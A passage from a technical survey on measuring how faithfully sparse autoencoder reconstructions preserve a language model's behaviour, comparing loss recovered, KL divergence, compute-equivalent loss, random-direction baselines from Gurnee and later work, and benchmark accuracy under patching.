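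The score is high because the baseline has such a high loss. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through the network deletes everything the earlier layers computed. The ablated model in the example has a higher loss than a model that gives all 50,257 entries in GPT-2's vocabulary equal probability, which would have a loss of 10.8. With a baseline loss of 7, the same SAE would recover 80%.

A reader can't calculate the actual increase in loss from the percentage alone. They also need the original loss and the baseline loss, and papers use different baselines. *ScopeSAE* uses zero ablation, and *SharedSAE* uses mean ablation.

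The baseline also changes from layer to layer, which can reverse a ranking. For a control experiment, *ScopeSAE* trained a separate TopK SAE on each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The one at layer 1 raised the loss by 0.099 nats and scored 0.987. The one at layer 2 raised it by only 0.075 nats but scored lower, at 0.983. These figures imply that zeroing layer 1 raises the loss by about 7.6 nats and zeroing layer 2 by about 4.4, so the same increase in loss lowers the score less at layer 1. At the last layer, the SAE raised the loss by 0.389 nats, equivalent to choosing among almost 50% more tokens, and still scored 0.945.

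Scores near 1 also make differences between SAEs look smaller than they are. *SharedSAE* compares one dictionary that serves four language models with a dedicated SAE for each, and reports both loss recovered and KL:

| Language model | Loss recovered, dedicated | Loss recovered, shared | KL, dedicated | KL, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.974 | 0.958 | 0.186 | 0.309 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.937 | 0.933 | 0.399 | 0.438 |
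| OLMo-2 | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.262 | 0.279 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.970 | 0.968 | 0.246 | 0.293 |

On average, sharing the dictionary lowers loss recovered only slightly, from 0.963 to 0.957, but raises KL by 20%, and by 66% for Qwen3. The gap arises partly because loss recovered measures predictions against the text, while KL measures them against the original model's predictions. Even with the same reference point, the very large denominator of loss recovered would make such a change look small.

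### Stating the loss as training compute

Even the plain cross-entropy increase is hard to judge, because its significance depends on how low the model's loss was to begin with. A language model's loss falls quickly early in training, but later each further reduction takes far more computation than the last. An increase of half a nat may therefore cancel the gains from much more training in a good model than in a poor one.

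Gao and colleagues propose a unit that takes this into account, the amount of training compute that would produce a model with the same loss as the patched one. The conversion has three steps:

1. Plot the loss of models from one family, trained in the same way, against the compute spent on each.
2. Find the point on the curve where the loss equals that of the patched model.
3. Divide the compute at that point by the compute that went into the original.

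A made-up curve shows how much this changes the picture. Suppose loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute, so that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The fraction of compute that remains after patching is then

$$\frac{C_q}{C_p} = \left(\frac{\text{CE}_p}{\text{CE}_q}\right)^{20}$$

For the model whose loss rose from 2 nats to 3, the fraction of effective training compute that remains is $(2/3)^{20}$, or about 0.03%, even though the SAE recovered 91% of the loss. The same increase in loss removes a larger share of the compute when the starting loss is lower. A rise from 4.0 to 4.5 nats leaves 9% of the compute, while a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 leaves 1%.

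The best-known real figure dates from 2024 and concerns GPT-4, since overtaken by much stronger models. When Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstructions of their SAE with 16 million latents, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. By the zero-ablation measure, the same SAE recovered 98.2%. Both numbers describe one experiment, and most readers would draw opposite conclusions from them. (The toy curve gives a similar pair: a rise from 2 nats to 2.24 leaves a tenth of the compute and recovers 97.8% with a baseline of 13.)

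Few researchers can copy this method because it requires a series of models trained the same way at different scales, which OpenAI had for GPT-4. Others have to use a curve from another family of models, and the result is very sensitive to the curve's shape.

Two models with equal loss can also have different abilities. A model trained with a tenth of the compute never acquired some of GPT-4's knowledge, whereas the patched GPT-4 still has all its later layers and may fail in different places. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of individual latents. An SAE can correctly identify some real concepts and miss many others, and the loss may not matter to a researcher who needs only the ones it found. Still, the conversion shows that 98.2% should not be read as near-perfect fidelity.

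KL divergence is similarly hard to compare across model sizes. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase or the second half of a word, and a large model that has lost most of its finer abilities may still get them right. At the same average KL, a large model could therefore have lost far more structure than a small one.

### Lower loss from a changed model

Because cross-entropy depends on the actual next token, a patched model can improve on the original without resembling it. Suppose the original gives two tokens the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the patched model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the first token is the correct one. Then

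$$\Delta\text{CE} = \log\frac{0.6}{0.8} \approx -0.29$$

$$D_{\text{KL}} = 0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.10$$

The loss has fallen by 0.29 nats, so loss recovered exceeds 1, the score for a perfect reconstruction. The KL of 0.10 shows that the predictions have changed. Top-1 agreement doesn't detect the change because both models still give the first token the highest probability.

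If the second token had been correct, the loss would have risen by 0.69. If the first token is correct in 60% of such cases, the probability the original model assigns it, the loss rises by 0.10 on average, which equals the KL divergence. The added confidence lowers the average loss only if the first token is correct more than about 71% of the time, which would mean that the original model's 60% was too low for this text.

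*ScopeSAE* reports the same thing in real models, under the name "reconstruction-better-than-original". Its method patches one layer per token, and the layer varies from token to token. At each position, the researchers compute the gradient of the next token's log-probability with respect to the activation at each of several middle layers, and multiply it by the activation. They select the layer with the highest product, which estimates how much the activation contributes to the prediction. They train a single TopK SAE on the selected activations, and when they test it, they write each reconstruction back into the layer its activation came from.

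On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active latents per token, the patched model's loss was 0.197 nats lower than the original's, whereas an ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11 raised the loss by about 0.10 nats. But the SAE with the lower loss changed the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence of 495, over four times the 109 measured with the ordinary SAE. These KL values appear to be sums over 512-token passages, because the paper's training loss averages over texts rather than tokens. If so, they come to about 0.97 and 0.21 nats per token.

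The main experiments use the true next token to choose the layer, during both training and evaluation, although the activation that the SAE encodes depends only on earlier tokens. This could leak the answer into the test, so the researchers repeated the whole procedure with the model's own top prediction in place of the true token. The loss fell by 0.206 nats, about as much as before, so the effect doesn't depend on knowing the true token. Only this version could work in free-running generation, where no true next token exists.

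The gain depends on whether the original model's top prediction was right. When the true token guided the choice of layer, the loss fell by 0.438 nats where that prediction was right and rose by 0.144 where it was wrong. When the model's own prediction guided the choice, the loss fell by 0.469 nats and rose by 0.167, respectively. As in the two-token example, the patched model puts more weight on tokens that were already likely under the original model.

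Measurements inside the model fit this account. At the selected layer, the part of the activation along the gradient was 28% longer in the median reconstruction, and the rest was 13% shorter. Adding back the part of the error perpendicular to the gradient raised the loss by 0.33 nats. The researchers conclude that the SAE removes material irrelevant to the prediction, and that the high KL reflects sharper predictions rather than corruption.

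Sharper predictions misrepresent what the original model does, even if they are useful to someone who only wants better predictions. Some of the material described as irrelevant evidently limited the original model's confidence. The effect also varies a great deal, with 0.12 nats in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.15 nats in Qwen2.5-0.5B, both instruction-tuned. An SAE is unlikely to have added that much knowledge of language to the smaller model. The evaluation used web text, while instruction tuning adapts a model to conversations, so the original may have been poorly adjusted to the test, which would leave easy room for improvement.

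A decrease in cross-entropy indicates that the model's predictions changed, just as an increase does. They may also have changed when the net difference is zero, since gains at some tokens can cancel losses at others. KL divergence avoids this cancellation because it can't be negative at any position.

### Training the SAE on the model's output

If output divergence is the better test, a designer can also make it the training objective. In end-to-end training, the SAE's reconstruction goes into the language model at every training step, and the loss is the resulting KL divergence plus a sparsity penalty:

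$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The language model's weights stay frozen, but gradients must pass back through all its later layers to reach the SAE, so each training step takes much more compute than comparing two stored vectors. However, this training lets the SAE use its few active latents for directions that affect predictions and ignore large directions that don't.

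KL fine-tuning is a cheaper variant. The designer first trains an SAE on reconstruction and then adds the KL term for a short second phase. *ScopeSAE* includes such an experiment, in which the researchers froze the encoder and trained only the decoder, on about 20 million further tokens, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + 0.1\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The KL fell from 495 to 98, slightly below that of the ordinary TopK SAE, while the cross-entropy change rose from −0.20 to +0.07. Bringing the patched model closer to the original made it worse at predicting the text, so the two measures would have led to opposite choices on this SAE.

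Because the encoder was frozen, each latent was active on the same original activations as before. People name latents mostly by when they are active, so the names would have stayed the same. A fivefold improvement in output fidelity came entirely from adjusting the decoder's directions, so it is hard to treat KL as a measure of whether the SAE has found the right concepts.

Another variant measures the divergence at later tokens, because an SAE trained only on nearby predictions might fail to capture information that the model stores for later use. *Predictive Concept Decoders* tests both versions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using web text cut into passages of three 16-token segments. The reconstructions replace the model's activations in the middle segment. One group of SAEs is trained on the KL in that segment, and another on the KL in the segment after it.

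They then judged these SAEs by how interpretable their latents were and by how well single latents could detect facts about a user, such as marital status. Both kinds of KL training stopped improving with more data, and detection got worse. SAEs trained on reconstruction with 50 active latents kept improving and overtook the paper's main method. They suggest that KL training can capture the relevant information with fewer latents, but that the KL objective may be too easy, eventually leaving the SAE with little to learn from. These tests don't measure output fidelity, where KL training should have its advantage.

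A more basic risk is that an SAE trained only on the output may reconstruct the wrong activation, because later layers turn many different activations into the same prediction. Suppose a model continues in French depending on the sum of two coordinates of its activation, one for French grammar and one for French place names. On a sentence with French grammar and no place names, the activation is $(2, 0)$. If the SAE reconstructs it as $(0, 2)$, the sum is unchanged, so the predictions are identical and the KL is zero. But the active latent represents place names that aren't in the sentence, and a researcher who trusted the SAE would describe a computation that the model never performed.

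Ordinary reconstruction training would not produce that solution, because its squared error is 8. This is a reason to keep an MSE term alongside the KL term, as in the fine-tuning experiment, and to report both errors for any SAE trained on outputs. Once an SAE has been trained on KL, a low KL on similar text mainly shows that the training worked, so an independent test needs a different kind of text or measurement.

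### Which text the evaluator uses

All four measures are averages over a chosen text, and their values can vary greatly with that choice. The standard choice is web text, because it is plentiful and language models are trained on it. However, most people use language models as chat assistants, where a chat template adds special tokens, not found in web pages, to mark who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends.

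Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, trained SAEs for chat models on three kinds of data, about 41 million tokens each. The first set of SAEs was trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text, cut into blocks of 2,048 tokens. The second was trained on conversations joined end to end and cut into blocks of the same size, so a token could attend to an unrelated earlier conversation. For the third, which used their own method, FAST, they applied the chat template and passed each conversation through the model separately. The table gives the percentage change in cross-entropy on held-out conversations. Width is the number of latents relative to the length of the activation.

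| Chat model | Layer | Width | Trained on the Pile | Trained on joined conversations | Trained with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 16× | +51.43 | +39.86 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14 | 16× | +11.96 | +9.97 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 16× | +19.57 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 8× | +4.67 | −2.03 | −0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 8× | −2.17 | +0.36 | −0.04 |

An evaluator who tested the first of these SAEs only on web text could easily have missed that it raises the model's loss on conversations by half. The size of the effect varies between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, even the SAE trained on the Pile changed the loss by only about 2%. That change was a decrease, but a lower loss doesn't prove that the SAE is faithful to the original model.

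Much of the difference in reconstruction error is at the special tokens. For one SAE on Qwen2.5-7B, training on the Pile gave 23 times the squared error of FAST at special tokens, but only 1.5 times over all tokens. The large MSE gains in Li and colleagues' abstract are only for special tokens. These tokens are few, so they have little weight in an average over the whole text, but they include the position from which the assistant begins its answer.

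FAST also gave a lower KL divergence, about a third of the value for joined conversations at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Limiting FAST to 2,048 tokens made almost no difference, so longer context doesn't explain the result. However, the absolute values are suspiciously low. The JumpReLU SAEs in this comparison have less than a ten-thousandth of the squared error of the ReLU SAEs at the same layer and width. Differences between designs are normally much smaller, which suggests that these SAEs use very many latents per token, and low error achieved that way has little value. The training texts may rank the same for sparser SAEs, but the losses may not stay near zero.

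A third option is to use text the model wrote itself. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaithfulSAE* that web text can contain material a model never learned to handle, and that SAEs trained on it may pick up patterns of the data instead of the model. They had each model write about 100 million tokens, given only the beginning-of-text token, and trained TopK SAEs on this text. For comparison, they trained others on the Pile and on FineWeb, a newer collection of web pages. They measured the cross-entropy increase on five sets of text, including the models' own samples, for models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

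SAEs trained on the Pile did about as well as those trained on the models' own samples, while those trained on FineWeb did clearly worse. The Pile, like FineWeb, is outside data and comes largely from the web, so the experiment shows that two large and seemingly similar text collections can produce SAEs of different fidelity. It doesn't show that a model's own text is needed. The generated text lacks variety in how it starts. In Gemma 2B's samples, only 0.4% of the vocabulary ever appeared as the first token.

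Self-generated text is more useful for evaluation than this mixed result suggests. When the original model samples a text from its own probabilities, the expected increase in cross-entropy at each position equals the KL divergence between the original and patched models' predictions, so the patched model can't score better on average by being more confident. Added up over the text, these values also measure how much the two models' distributions over whole texts differ. Self-generated text is also closer than a web page to what the model produces in use. But the text is still fixed, so it doesn't include the patched model's own mistakes.

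## Reconstruction errors compared with other changes of the same size

KL divergence alone doesn't show whether a reconstruction error changes the model's predictions because of its size or its direction. To test this, an experimenter can measure the distance between each token's activation and its reconstruction, then replace the reconstruction with a point at the same distance from the activation but in a different direction. If the reconstruction changes the predictions more than the substitute does, the difference can't be due to the size of the error.

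### Why errors of equal length have unequal effects

For small errors, the role of direction follows from the formula for KL divergence. Suppose patching changes the model's score for vocabulary entry $v$ by $\delta_v$. Putting the new scores through the softmax gives, exactly,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \log\sum_v p(v)\,e^{\delta_v} - \sum_v p(v)\,\delta_v$$

Expanding the exponential and the logarithm to second order leaves

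$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_v p(v)\,\delta_v^2 - \Big(\sum_v p(v)\,\delta_v\Big)^2\Big]$$

The bracketed expression is the variance of the score changes, weighted by the original probabilities, so raising every score equally has no effect. The terms proportional to $\delta$ cancel. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) shows the same cancellation in its derivation for models that zero some of their activations.

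The remaining step leads from the scores back to the activation. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the rate at which each score changes with each number in the activation. Patching subtracts the error $e$ from the activation, so $\delta \approx -Je$, and

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top G\,e, \qquad G = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) use this sensitivity matrix $G$ to define a distance between activations based on the model's predictions, and contrast it with the ordinary distance that SAE training minimizes. The order of the two models in the KL matters for large changes but not here, because both orders have the same quadratic term, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes.

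Take an activation with only two numbers and a model that gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each. Raising the first number by 1 adds 2 to A's score, raising the second by 1 adds 0.2, and neither affects B's score. Then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

An error of 0.3 in the first number gives a KL of about $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.09 = 0.045$. The same error in the second gives 0.00045, a hundredth as much. An error along $(-0.1, 1)$ has no effect. Errors of length 0.3 in random directions give an average KL of about 0.023, so an error in the first number alone gives about twice the KL of a random error of the same length.

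### Gurnee's experiment on GPT-2 small

Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, made this comparison on GPT-2 small and started the debate about it. He used publicly available residual-stream SAEs with 32 latents per dimension and ran them on 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, about 2 million tokens in all. He patched one layer at a time, at every token, with several kinds of replacement:

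| Replacement for the activation | What it tests | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction | the usual swap | high |
| Reconstruction stretched to the original length | whether restoring the length helps | slightly higher |
| Random point at the same distance | the effect of the error's length alone | much lower |
| Random vector with the same cosine similarity, at the original or the reconstructed length | the effect of the angle alone | about the same as for the random point |
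| Original activation shortened to the reconstruction's length | the effect of shrinkage alone | almost zero |

Depending on the layer, the reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL of random points at the same distance, and 2 to 4 times the average increase in cross-entropy. Where the small-error formula holds, KL grows with the square of the error's length, so a random error would need to be 1.5 to 2.1 times as long to produce the same KL. The whole distribution of KL values was higher for the reconstructions, so a few extreme tokens don't explain the gap.

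Gurnee's controls rule out uniform shrinkage as the cause, but not uneven shrinkage, because underestimating some latents more than others also changes the direction of the reconstruction. The issue came up in the comments, where one reader had proposed fine-tuning SAEs to correct each latent's shrinkage separately.

Errors might also add up across tokens. When the patch covers a whole passage, $e$ in the formula becomes one long vector containing every token's error, and $G$ has extra entries linking the positions. The contributions from these entries average out if the errors are random and independent, but they can accumulate if the SAE makes similar errors at many tokens. Gurnee therefore repeated the experiment with only token 32 patched. The reconstruction still gave more than twice the KL of the random point at that token. The same was true at the next token in every layer except the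 last.

The gap varied greatly between tokens. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random points at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, but many did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at others, but token frequency made no difference. The gap was much smaller for SAEs trained on attention outputs instead of the residual stream, whose reconstructions had 0.9 to 1.7 times the KL of the random points.

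Gurnee did not claim to know the cause. One of his hypotheses was that random points are a poor comparison. If activations used only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model ignored the rest, half of a random error's squared length would fall in the ignored dimensions, and a ratio of 2 would be unsurprising. By the same reasoning, his ratios for GPT-2 small would result if the SAE errors lay within about 170 to 350 equally sensitive directions out of 768. He also suggested that the SAEs might be undertrained or might omit features that are active on most tokens. For example, GPT-2's representation of token position takes up about 20 dimensions, and an SAE with few active latents per token can hardly use 20 of them for position.

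One commenter thought the result might even be weak evidence in favour of SAEs. On this view, later layers read the activation along many directions and filter out small changes. A random error is nearly perpendicular to each of these directions, so it changes each reading only slightly and is filtered out. If an SAE had found the right directions but misjudged the strength of a few latents, its error would be concentrated in a few readings, where it would be too large to be filtered out. Gurnee replied that this should make nearly every reconstruction unusually harmful, whereas his results for individual tokens were mixed.

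### More realistic random changes

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested whether the random baseline was the problem. They replaced the random directions with differences between pairs of activations. In one version, both activations came from the dataset. In the other, both were random vectors with the same average and covariance as real activations, so they varied most in the same directions. Lee and Heimersheim then scaled each difference to the length of the SAE's error and added it to the activation being perturbed.

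Earlier work moved the activation directly towards another one, which also subtracts part of the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction increases the damage, so including it would have made the baseline too damaging. Their baseline instead uses pairs of activations that don't include the one under test.

Matching the covariance matters because it can change how harmful the same error looks in the same model. In the two-number example, suppose the first number has a standard deviation of 3 and the second a standard deviation of 1. Random changes with this covariance, scaled to a length of 0.3, put three quarters of their squared length into the first number on average. Their average KL is 0.034, compared with 0.023 for directions chosen uniformly. The error in the first number therefore looks 1.3 times as harmful as the covariance-matched baseline, but twice as harmful as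 the uniform one.

On GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's finding for uniformly random directions. With either of the new baselines, the average KL was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, the two were almost the same for SAEs with a range of L0 values. The comparison varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. They also cautioned that they relied mainly on averages and that the pattern was less clear in individual cases.

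This largely rebuts the claim that SAE errors are abnormal, but the reconstructions still damage the predictions as much as before, since only the baseline changed. The new baseline, the difference between two real activations, adds content from one unrelated text and subtracts content from another. Merely matching this baseline is a low standard for a method meant to preserve what the model uses, because it means the SAE's errors are about as harmful as an arbitrary mixture of unrelated content.

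Lee and Heimersheim also extended the errors beyond their actual length. Among ordinary SAEs at layer 6, errors from those with lower L0 did more damage at equal length, so sparser codes can do harm through the direction of their errors as well as the size. In contrast, errors from SAEs trained end to end on the model's output caused little KL up to a length of about 50, after which the KL rose steeply. The average distance between two activations at this layer is about 82.

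### Reconstructions as destinations

If reconstructions were abnormal inputs, the model should respond differently when an activation moves towards a reconstruction than when it moves towards a real activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved the layer-1 activation of the last token in 10-token prompts towards various targets, in steps of length 0.5, and measured how far the final-layer activation moved. The final-layer activation typically changed slowly at first and then jumped, and they recorded the step at which it changed fastest. An earlier jump means the model is more sensitive to that direction.

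| Target | Average step of the fastest change |
|---|---|
| Real activation from another prompt | 41.11 |
| SAE reconstruction of such an activation | 41.49 |
| Synthetic activation, latents matched for frequency and for similarity of direction | 43.48 |
| Synthetic activation, latents matched for frequency only | 49.61 |
| Random vector with the average and covariance of real activations | 52.49 |

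Reconstructions behaved almost exactly like real activations, while arbitrary combinations of latents did not. When Giglemiani and colleagues adjusted the steps to each target's distance, the jump came slightly later for reconstructions (step 53.34) than for real activations (step 51.60). They attribute the difference to some loss of information in the SAE.

This test is less sensitive to reconstruction error than Gurnee's. The target reconstructions were about 40 units away on average, and the jump came after about 20, so an error in the reconstruction has limited influence on when the jump occurs. The results show that, at one layer of one small model, moving an activation towards a reconstruction takes it in roughly the right direction. They can't show how much replacing an activation with its own reconstruction harms the model's predictions.

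Giglemiani and colleagues measured distance at the final layer because KL curves can mislead in this kind of experiment. The KL curve looked like a step even when they moved the activation just before the model computes its scores, where no later layers could filter the change. Such a curve starts flat because KL grows quadratically for very small changes, so doubling the change quadruples a KL that is still close to zero.

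### The part of the error that a linear map can predict

The baseline experiments treat the error as a single vector. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark split it into two parts:

$$\epsilon(x) = Bx + n(x)$$

They fitted the matrix $B$ by least squares, so $Bx$ is the part of the error that a linear map can predict from the activation. The remainder, $n(x)$, is the nonlinear error. They used publicly available SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the maps on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000.

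The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. It predicted less for SAEs that were wider or had more active latents. A separate linear probe predicted the error's squared length better, explaining 70–95% of its variance. Shrinkage accounts for little of this predictability. If the SAE only shortened activations, $Bx$ would point in the same direction as $x$, but their cosine similarity was about 0.5.

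A predictable error means the SAE mostly fails to capture certain regions of activation space. This fits Lee and Heimersheim's results, because an error that follows the activation tends to lie in directions where activations vary, and uniformly random points match it poorly. Adding $Bx$ back would improve the reconstruction, but it isn't an easy repair because $Bx$ is a dense vector that comes directly from the original activation, without passing through the latents people hope to interpret.

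Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part consists largely of features the SAE hasn't learned yet and dense structure that no sparse code could capture. They attribute most of the nonlinear part to errors the SAE makes when estimating the features it has learned. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but small.

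If a poor encoder caused the nonlinear error, choosing the latents more carefully should reduce it. The researchers kept the decoder fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents. The total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. A regression on the outputs of SAEs for earlier parts of the model explained somewhat more of the nonlinear error (4–14%), so at least some of it carries information about earlier computation.

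They added each part of the error back to the reconstruction separately at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the cross-entropy increase disappeared. Each part accounted for a share of the increase roughly proportional to its size, though the linear part may have accounted for slightly more. In one SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, the two parts were about equal in size, so each would account for roughly half of the increase. An explanation that covers only missing features, or only mistakes by the SAE, would therefore leave out much of the increase.

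### Evidence from larger models

Gurnee asked other researchers to repeat his comparison on their own models, but nobody seems to have published the full set of tests on a model much larger than GPT-2 small. Engels and colleagues later wrote that the gap he found disappears with a better baseline, although Lee and Heimersheim found that this depends on the layer. Zaher and colleagues instead cite the gap as one of several unexplained differences between layers.

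In their own study of all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they find that the geometry of the activations predicts how quickly the reconstruction error falls as SAEs get wider. They don't test how the errors affect the output. Computing the sensitivity matrix would require a new $J$ for every activation, which they consider too much computation at this scale.

*Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) replaces the layer 3 activation in Llama-3.1-8B with the output of a trained network that isn't an SAE, and scales the resulting error from zero to twice its actual length. At a quarter of the actual length, the KL was 0.21, and the model's top token was unchanged at only 73.4% of positions. Most of the degradation occurred before the error reached three quarters of its actual length. If the KL had kept growing quadratically, it would have reached only 14% of its value at twice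 the actual length by that point. The formula explains why direction matters, but it can't be used to extrapolate from small errors to large ones.

Recent studies of other interventions have used stricter controls. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates the activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, which separates the effect of changing direction from the effect of shrinkage. It records the smallest angle at which the later layers respond strongly. To test directions that represent a concept, it uses the difference between the activations of matched prompts, and the control is the same difference for randomly paired prompts.

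*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which tries to stop models from revealing personal information, takes its control directions from the SAE itself. For each latent $f$ under test, the researchers pick 20 other latents $g$ from the same dictionary and make a change of the same size along each of their directions:

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha\, m_t\, \frac{W_{\text{dec}}[g]}{\|W_{\text{dec}}[g]\|_2}, \qquad m_t = \big\|z_t[f]\,W_{\text{dec}}[f]\big\|_2$$

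Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The researchers worried that uniformly random directions would be too disruptive, because they lead away from the region where real activations lie. Gurnee's results instead raised the concern that such directions have too little effect. Both concerns are reasons not to use uniformly random directions as the only control.

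### Reading an output score next to its baseline

A matched baseline helps identify why an SAE scores badly. Suppose two SAEs for the same layer both have a KL of 0.20. Replacing each SAE's errors with differences between real activations, scaled to the same length, gives a KL of 0.20 for the first SAE and 0.08 for the second. The first SAE's errors are about as harmful as expected for their length, so the main way to improve it is to make its reconstructions closer to the activations. The second SAE's errors are shorter but lie in worse directions, so training it to preserve the model's output is more likely to help.

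Experimenters should report the KL itself, not only the ratio between the two values, because an SAE with enormous errors could have a ratio of 1 and still ruin the model's predictions. They should also state which random changes they used as the baseline, since that choice can make the same SAE look several times worse than random or about the same as random.

The same control works for outputs other than next-token probabilities. If a patched model answers fewer questions correctly, the experimenter can rerun the questions with matched changes at the same layer and tokens. A similar drop in accuracy would suggest that the task is sensitive to any realistic disturbance of that size, while a much smaller drop would point to something the SAE in particular fails to preserve.

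## Benchmarks answered by the patched model

An ability that matters at only a few tokens has little effect on an average over text. Suppose predicting one token in a thousand in a story requires remembering who owns an object, and an SAE's reconstruction errors remove that ability, raising the loss at those tokens by 5 nats. The average loss rises by only 0.005 nats. A benchmark, which is a set of questions with known answers, can test that ability in every question. The experimenter gives it to both the original and the patched model and compares their accuracy.

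Accuracy is easier to interpret than nats, but it should be compared with the score from random guessing. Guessing gets 25% on four-option questions, so if patching lowers accuracy from 45% to 35%, the model loses half of its advantage over guessing.

Most benchmarks are still fixed-text evaluations. In multiple-choice scoring, the evaluator feeds in the question followed by each option and picks the option the model gives the highest probability, so the model never has to continue text it has generated. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of compressing text into learned input vectors, found that imperfect reconstruction of the text hardly changed accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmarks HellaSwag and ARC, although small errors could greatly change generated text. A good multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a patched model can write a long answer or, if it controls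 a robot, complete a task.

### GPT-2 small on short and long passages

In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Evan Anders and Joseph Bloom tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage. The model got 26.6% right without an SAE. When they patched one layer at a time, accuracy fell a little for early layers and much more for late layers. They tentatively suggest that this is because later activations contain more features, while the SAEs all have the same number of latents. This pattern isn't general, since *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) reports that later-layer reconstructions preserve the output better.

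The average loss would have given a different ranking. Patching layer 10 and patching layer 11 led to about the same loss on the LAMBADA passages, but the model answered fewer questions correctly with layer 11 patched. On ordinary web text, layer 11 had even looked slightly better than layer 10. (With 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 27% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring layers could be chance.)

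Anders and Bloom also sorted the passages by whether both models, neither model or only one answered correctly. The change in average loss and the squared error of the reconstructions each had roughly the same distribution in every group. This can happen because the average loss covers every token of the passage, while the answer depends only on the last prediction.

Whether the model answers correctly depends on the probabilities of other words as well as the correct one. In some passages, the patched model gave the correct word a lower probability than the original model did but still answered correctly. Anders and Bloom think the words the original model ranked higher had lost even more probability. For example, the correct word might fall from 0.20 to 0.15 while the original model's top-ranked word falls from 0.25 to 0.10.

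They found no set of passages on which the patch hurt performance at every layer. For the same passage, patching one layer could improve performance and patching another could hurt it, which they describe as quasi-random error.

The results on the Children's Book Test were very different from those on LAMBADA, where the early-layer SAEs had looked almost harmless. In this test, the model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing noun in the next one. These passages are much longer than the 128-token sequences used to train the SAEs. Unpatched, GPT-2 small scored 41.9% on 1,000 passages. It scored about 0% with an early layer patched, and kept about two thirds of its original accuracy with a later layer patched.

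Length is probably the main cause, because the damage beyond 128 tokens on ordinary web text was also worst in the early layers. A commenter suggested that the SAEs could not represent positions that were absent from their training. Someone replied that this was true for layer 0 but doubted it for later layers, where position makes up only a small part of the activation.

### Questions about images

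In the LLaVA-NeXT experiment described earlier, a patch at the image tokens preserved accuracy, but a patch at all tokens reduced it to near chance. The experiment used three benchmarks. MMMU and its harder version, MMMU-Pro, test knowledge of many academic subjects, and A-OKVQA contains questions about pictures whose answers require general knowledge.

Rajaram and colleagues blamed the collapse on a mismatch with their training captions, and their other results give this some support. On held-out captions, the loss recovered was fairly close to that of published SAEs for text-only models, so the reconstructions worked better on familiar material. But loss recovered is a lenient measure, and these SAEs averaged only about five active latents per token, far below the 20 to 200 that the SAEBench researchers recommend testing. Five latents may be enough for a caption but too few for a multiple-choice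 question. Training an equally sparse SAE on such questions would help show whether the mismatch or the sparsity caused the collapse.

The good result at the image tokens also needs a control. Rajaram and colleagues found that setting the image tokens' activations to zero after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions, apparently because the model had already moved the information it needed to the text tokens. They trained SAEs at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. At the last three, the model might answer well even with poor reconstructions of the image tokens. Asking the same questions with those activations set to zero would show whether it does.

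### Scores for Gemma 2 and newer open models

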